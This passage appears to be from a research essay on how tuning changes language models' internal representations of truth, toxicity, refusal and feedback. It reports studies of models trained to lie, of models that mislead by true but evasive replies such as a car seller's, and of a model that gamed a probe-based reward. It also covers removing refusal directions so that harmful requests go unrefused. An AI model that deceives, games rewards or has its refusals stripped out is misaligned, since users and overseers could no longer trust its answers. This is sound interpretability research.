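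Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A probe trained on these cases detected almost perfectly whether the model had abandoned its original answer, which was not necessarily correct.

Probes are less reliable when models have been trained to give false answers than when they are prompted to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. A post on *Did you lie?* reports that the median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models. The models may still represent the correct information in a form that these probes don't detect.

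Finding correct information behind a wrong answer is compatible with at least three explanations, which predict different results if a researcher erases it. Suppose a model gets 20% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right:

| Role of the correct information | Correct answers after erasing it |
|---|---|
| the model doesn't use it | 20% |
| the model uses it to choose the wrong answer | about 50% |
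| the model uses it, but a user's wrong suggestion usually outweighs it | close to 0% |

In the second case, the erasure removes the information the model used to avoid the correct answer, so it answers at random. A researcher who counted only a fall in accuracy as a sign of use would conclude that this model doesn't use the information, although its wrong answers depend on it. The percentages assume that the erasure removes only this information and leaves no other copy of it.

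Counting false answers can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a model selling a car that was damaged in an accident might answer a question about accidents by saying that the car passed its last inspection. The model could be using the fact of the accident to choose this reply. A researcher would need to measure both whether the reply is true and whether the buyer ends up with a false belief.

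### The same edit in a pretrained model and a tuned one

Suppose an author wrongly writes that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil, and a pretrained model is continuing the text from "The capital of Australia is". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes the view that pretraining gives models a bias towards embodying the writer of a text. If so, the model should predict "Sydney". A user then shows the same text to a tuned assistant and asks for the real capital, and the assistant answers "Canberra".

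As an invented example, suppose the pretrained model assigns a 10% probability to the author being reliable. It also assigns a 90% probability to the true capital if the author is reliable and to the wrong city if the author is misinformed. If the only options are Canberra and Sydney, the overall probability of "Sydney" is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%.

A researcher could edit either the record of whether the author's earlier statements are true or the record of which city is the capital. If both models use these records in the way described, the results should be:

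| Edit | Pretrained model | Tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| none | "Sydney", 82% | "Canberra", 95% |
| mark the author's earlier statements as true, so that the author seems 90% reliable | "Canberra", 82% | "Canberra", about 95% |
| mark Sydney as the capital instead of Canberra | "Canberra", 82% | "Sydney", 95% |

The last edit makes the pretrained model's answer true and the assistant's answer false. If the author does write "Sydney" next, the edit raises the pretrained model's loss from 0.20 to 1.71, so its output is worse by the standard it was trained on. A researcher who scored both models by truth would conclude that damaging the pretrained model's record of the facts had improved the model.

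Seeing both of these opposite changes would be much better evidence of use than seeing either alone. A direction that only makes "Canberra" more likely would do so in both models. If the pretrained model had instead learned that misinformed people often name Sydney, and did not use the real capital to choose its answer, it should still answer "Sydney" when Sydney is marked as the capital.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (*Are Language Models Rational?*, 2024) would call such a record a belief only in the tuned model, because they hold that beliefs are correct when they are true and that pretraining doesn't set this standard. Whether we call the record a belief doesn't change its effect on the output.

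A truth direction from one model may not work in another, so a failed edit might only mean that the researcher used the wrong direction. It would be easier to start with one tuned model and two instructions, one to answer the question correctly and the other to continue the text as its author would. The researcher could then make the same edit in both runs, before the answer begins, and check whether it moves the two answers in opposite directions.

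## How tuning changes which representations are used

A truth direction found in a pretrained model might fail in the tuned version because tuning moved the direction, or because the direction no longer affects the model's output. To find out which, researchers run the same test on the model before and after tuning. Tuning can leave a representation's role unchanged, stop it from affecting the output, give it a new role, or create a representation that the pretrained model lacked.

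### Truth directions that work in both models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with two tuned versions. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other, Meta's Instruct model, had been through every tuning stage. Each prompt began with four labelled statements so that even the pretrained model would label a fifth "TRUE" or "FALSE".

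They first looked for where each model retrieves facts. They copied activations from the run on "The city of Paris is in France" into the run on "The city of Seattle is in France", one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the label towards "TRUE". The maps for the pretrained and Instruct models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets, although they differed by up to half the scale at some positions.

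Du and colleagues also copied activations between the pretrained and tuned models. Copying from the pretrained model to the tuned ones almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. So the tuned models' later layers can still use the pretrained model's activations, but tuning has added something that the pretrained model's later layers can't use.

They then steered each model along a truth direction, which they found from a difference of averages, as Marks and Tegmark had. An effect of 0 means that the labels' probabilities didn't change, and 1 means that the model became certain of the opposite label. Each direction came from statements on other subjects than the test:

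| Test statements | Pretrained direction, pretrained model | Instruct direction, Instruct model | Pretrained direction, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| general facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The pretrained model's direction works about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction. This is strong evidence that both models respond to it in the same way, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. Du and colleagues took the direction from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its label, whereas Marks and Tegmark took theirs from the end of the statement. A direction from the last token might partly represent "write TRUE next", which tuning would probably not change. Reversing the labels in the four examples, so that "TRUE" marks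 false statements, would help to distinguish truth from the label the model is about to write.

### Toxic neurons that remain but are less active

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. They constructed the preference pairs themselves instead of collecting them from human raters. The preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation they had pushed towards toxicity with a probe.

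Lee and colleagues looked for MLP neurons whose contributions to the residual stream lined up with the probe's direction. Several of the neurons they found made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one neuron's contribution from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights, which all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. The toxic neurons remained but were less active, because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations they respond to. When Lee and colleagues multiplied by ten the weights that activate seven of these neurons, the score rose to 0.458, about what it was before tuning.

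The tuned model's later processing therefore still responds to what these neurons add, even though they add less in ordinary runs. Comparing the neurons' ordinary activity before and after tuning reveals this drop, but steering the tuned model would not.

Restoring the toxicity doesn't show that DPO worked by making these neurons less active, since amplifying them tenfold might produce toxic text however DPO had worked. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this more directly. They took four pretrained models and set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activity in the DPO-tuned version, leaving the rest of the model alone:

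| Model | Toxicity before tuning | After DPO | After changing only the toxic neurons | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones because this study used another toxicity classifier. In every model, most of DPO's effect came from outside the toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues found small changes in activity across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed activations less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed more. When they copied only the helpful changes into the pretrained models, they got 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. But this doesn't narrow down the mechanism much, because they changed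 about half of all the neurons and left out the ones that worked against the reduction.

The first study found that DPO can leave toxic neurons in place, where they can still affect the output, but it mistakenly treated their lower activity as the main explanation for DPO's effect.

Comparing weights isn't enough, because the toxic neurons kept almost the same weights while their activity fell. Du and colleagues found that pretrained and tuned models have mostly the same "entropy neurons", which affect how confident a prediction is without changing which token ranks highest. They conclude that these neurons can't explain why tuning changes a model's confidence, but the neurons' activity could still have changed. Copying that activity from one model into the other would better test whether they contribute to the change in confidence.

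### Existing directions with new effects

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by its R1 model. The tuned model often backtracks by writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the origin of this behaviour in the pretrained model.

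They ran both models on the same texts, which the tuned model had written. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the tuned model had backtracked, then subtracted the average over all the texts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated ones in a space this large would usually score close to 0.

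Adding either the pretrained model's direction or the tuned model's direction made the tuned model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither had this effect on the pretrained model. Since the directions and the intervention were the same, the difference must come from how the two models process the activation afterwards. The pretrained model's direction doesn't directly raise the logit of "wait" through the unembedding matrix, so adding it doesn't simply push the model to output that word. This direction had a clearly larger effect than the control vectors, although random noise also made the tuned model write "wait" somewhat more often.

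This is good evidence that tuning gave an existing direction a new effect, but the tuned model may not rely on it much. Ward and colleagues found the direction throughout the model's reasoning, including places where it didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Removing the direction would better test whether the model relies on it. It also isn't clear what the direction does in the pretrained model, because counting two words can't show any other effect.

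A second example is whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the pretrained models, they found one feature active mostly on known entities and another active mostly on unknown ones. For example, the first responds to the film "12 Angry Men" and the second to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

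They then changed these features in the 2B chat model, which Google had tuned to sometimes decline questions it couldn't answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. Adding random features had a much smaller effect. But the vectors they added were about twice as long as the whole activation, so this test gives little evidence about how the model uses these features when nothing is added.

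Ferrando and colleagues' removal test is more informative. They changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. This suggests that the chat model normally relies on the direction. The effects of these interventions were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The feature also seems to affect how the model recalls facts. When a model completes a sentence about an entity, some attention heads carry facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could recall facts about the entity. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that tuning repurposed a mechanism for recognising entities so that it also controls whether the model declines to answer. This is plausible, but they tested refusals only in the chat model. Ward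 and colleagues' evidence for a new role is stronger because they made the same change in both the base and tuned models.

### Features that look new

Tuned models also refuse harmful requests much more often than pretrained ones. For each of their models, Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same way as the truth direction, using harmful and harmless requests. The pretrained model's direction had little in common with those of the tuned models. They tested all three directions in the Instruct model:

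| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| pretrained model | 95% | 8% |

The Instruct model clearly relies on its own refusal direction and hardly at all on the pretrained model's. The model with only supervised fine-tuning could respond to the pretrained direction without depending on it. Adding that direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but with the direction removed, it still refused 99% of harmful ones.

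Du and colleagues also report that a tuned model's refusal direction works in the pretrained model, so the pretrained model's later layers must already be able to turn this direction into a refusal. Tuning may mainly have changed which requests activate the direction, rather than building the whole refusal mechanism. However, the pretrained model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its own "refusal" direction may mostly reflect whether a request is harmful. Comparing it with the tuned model's direction may therefore compare two different properties.

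Crosscoders offer a way to search for new features without choosing a property first. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one activity level for a given token but a separate direction in each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this method to the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the lengths of each feature's two directions:

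score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − pretrained length) / longer of the two)

If both directions have length 2, the score is 0.5, which suggests that the models share the feature. If the pretrained direction has length 0, the score is 1, and the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Many features that appear to be new after tuning are side effects of how researchers train the crosscoder. The usual training objective penalises long directions. If a feature contributes little to the pretrained model, training can reduce its direction there to zero while adding only a small error. The crosscoder can also represent the same information in the pretrained model with a different combination of features.

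Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well each feature's chat direction could explain the pretrained model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that had seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this test. The problem largely disappeared when they trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their length.

They then tested whether the new crosscoder's features affect the output. They took an activation from the middle of the pretrained model, added the contributions of some features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. At the start of an answer (tokens 2 to 10), the features that looked most specific to the chat model reduced this divergence by 50%. The same number of features that looked less specific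 reduced it by 6%.

This is good evidence that the chat model's later layers respond to the first group. Many of these features are active on the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers, and the pretrained model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the first group of features. Other features respond to false statements by the user or to different kinds of request the model refuses.

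But Minder and colleagues can't tell whether tuning created a feature or changed when an existing one is active. A feature's direction can also rotate during fine-tuning, according to Barez and colleagues, which could make an old feature look new. They recommend treating features that appear in only one model as hypotheses. A useful check would be to add such a feature to the pretrained model and run that model's own later layers on the result. If the feature had the same effect there, only the part of the model that activates it would need to be new.

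### Signals from the training feedback

If tuning rewards positive reviews, for example, the tuned model might develop an internal measure of how positive its text is. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for such measures in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that tuning causes and that improves the model's performance on the tuning task, so the model has to use the pattern for it to meet the definition.

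One of their tasks was close to RLHF, except that people had rated individual words rather than the model's answers. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, to train small models to continue film reviews. The reward came from these word ratings, which ranged from −4 to +4, so a text whose only rated words scored 3 and 2 would earn (3 + 2) / 5 = 1. For two other tasks, they used DPO, once with preferences for helpful and harmless answers and once with preferences for toxic ones.

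The researchers then trained probes on the tuned models' activations, using sets of similar sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The probes estimated how positive or negative the feedback on a text would be, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true feedback. They also checked whether the features behind the probes' predictions matched those GPT-4 had classified as relevant to the task.

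The probe's accuracy is evidence that the feedback signal can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. A pretrained model's activations probably also differ between "great" and "awful", so even a very accurate probe might be detecting a difference that existed before tuning. To test Marks and colleagues' definition, a researcher would have to remove the signal from the tuned model and check whether its reward falls, then make the same change in the pretrained model.

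Training might also make a model use a signal it previously didn't. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, studied a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on arithmetic puzzles. A probe separated correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but steering along the probe's direction changed accuracy by only −7 to +2 percentage points relative to steering along a random direction.

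Further training then used the probe's score as the reward. Accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points, depending on the starting model, because the model learned to produce stylistic features that the probe associated with correct answers. After this training, steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points, while steering along another direction that correlated with correctness still had little effect.

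If this result holds up, rewarding a decodable signal can give it a causal role while making the model worse at the original task. But the evidence is weak. The first steering test used 97 partial solutions, and a difference of about 7 points could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

### What a changed role says about the standard of success

Williams argues from training history that a tuned model's outputs need a different measure of success. The comparisons in this section don't depend on that claim. For example, Ward and colleagues counted words, and Du and colleagues measured the probability of a label. Such results can show that a direction's effect has changed, but they don't show whether the new output is better.

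Tuning can also change a representation's role without changing the standard for judging the model's outputs, or the reverse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned by predicting tokens that R1 had written, so by Williams's reasoning we should still judge it by how probable its text is, as with Alpaca, even though the backtracking direction has a new effect. The truth direction in Llama 3.1 Instruct has about the same effect as before tuning, but if tuning rewarded answers for being true, Williams would now judge the model's answers by their truth.

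Comparing the model before and after tuning can still help us decide which standard to apply to each effect. If an effect appears only after tuning, we need the tuning to explain it, so it makes sense to judge that effect by what the tuning rewarded. If the effect was already there, pretraining may explain it, and tuning may not have changed it.

The same feature can have effects of both kinds. Suppose a user asks the Gemma chat model when Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, was born. The model answers "I don't know," but after a researcher removes the "unknown" feature, it makes up a date. The made-up date could be a better prediction of ordinary text, because biographies usually give a date of birth and their writers rarely say they don't know it. But it is a worse answer by the standard of the chat model's tuning, which favored declining such questions. If the feature's effect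 on refusals arose during tuning, the tuning standard is the better one for judging it. The feature's effect on attention to names may predate tuning, so the loss on ordinary text might be a better measure of that effect.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. The toxicity studies used DPO, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained to imitate R1's outputs. Google used supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF to tune the Gemma 2 chat models, and the studies compared only the pretrained and final models.

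To test the effect of human ratings, a researcher could use RLHF to tune two copies of the same model on questions where a common belief is false. Raters for one copy would look up the answers, and raters for the other would rely on what they already believed. Before and after tuning, the researcher would make the same edits to each copy's representations of the facts and of what people believe, and measure how much its answers changed. If the representation of the facts gained influence in one copy and the representation of people's beliefs gained influence in the other, the difference in ratings would have changed which representation each copy uses.
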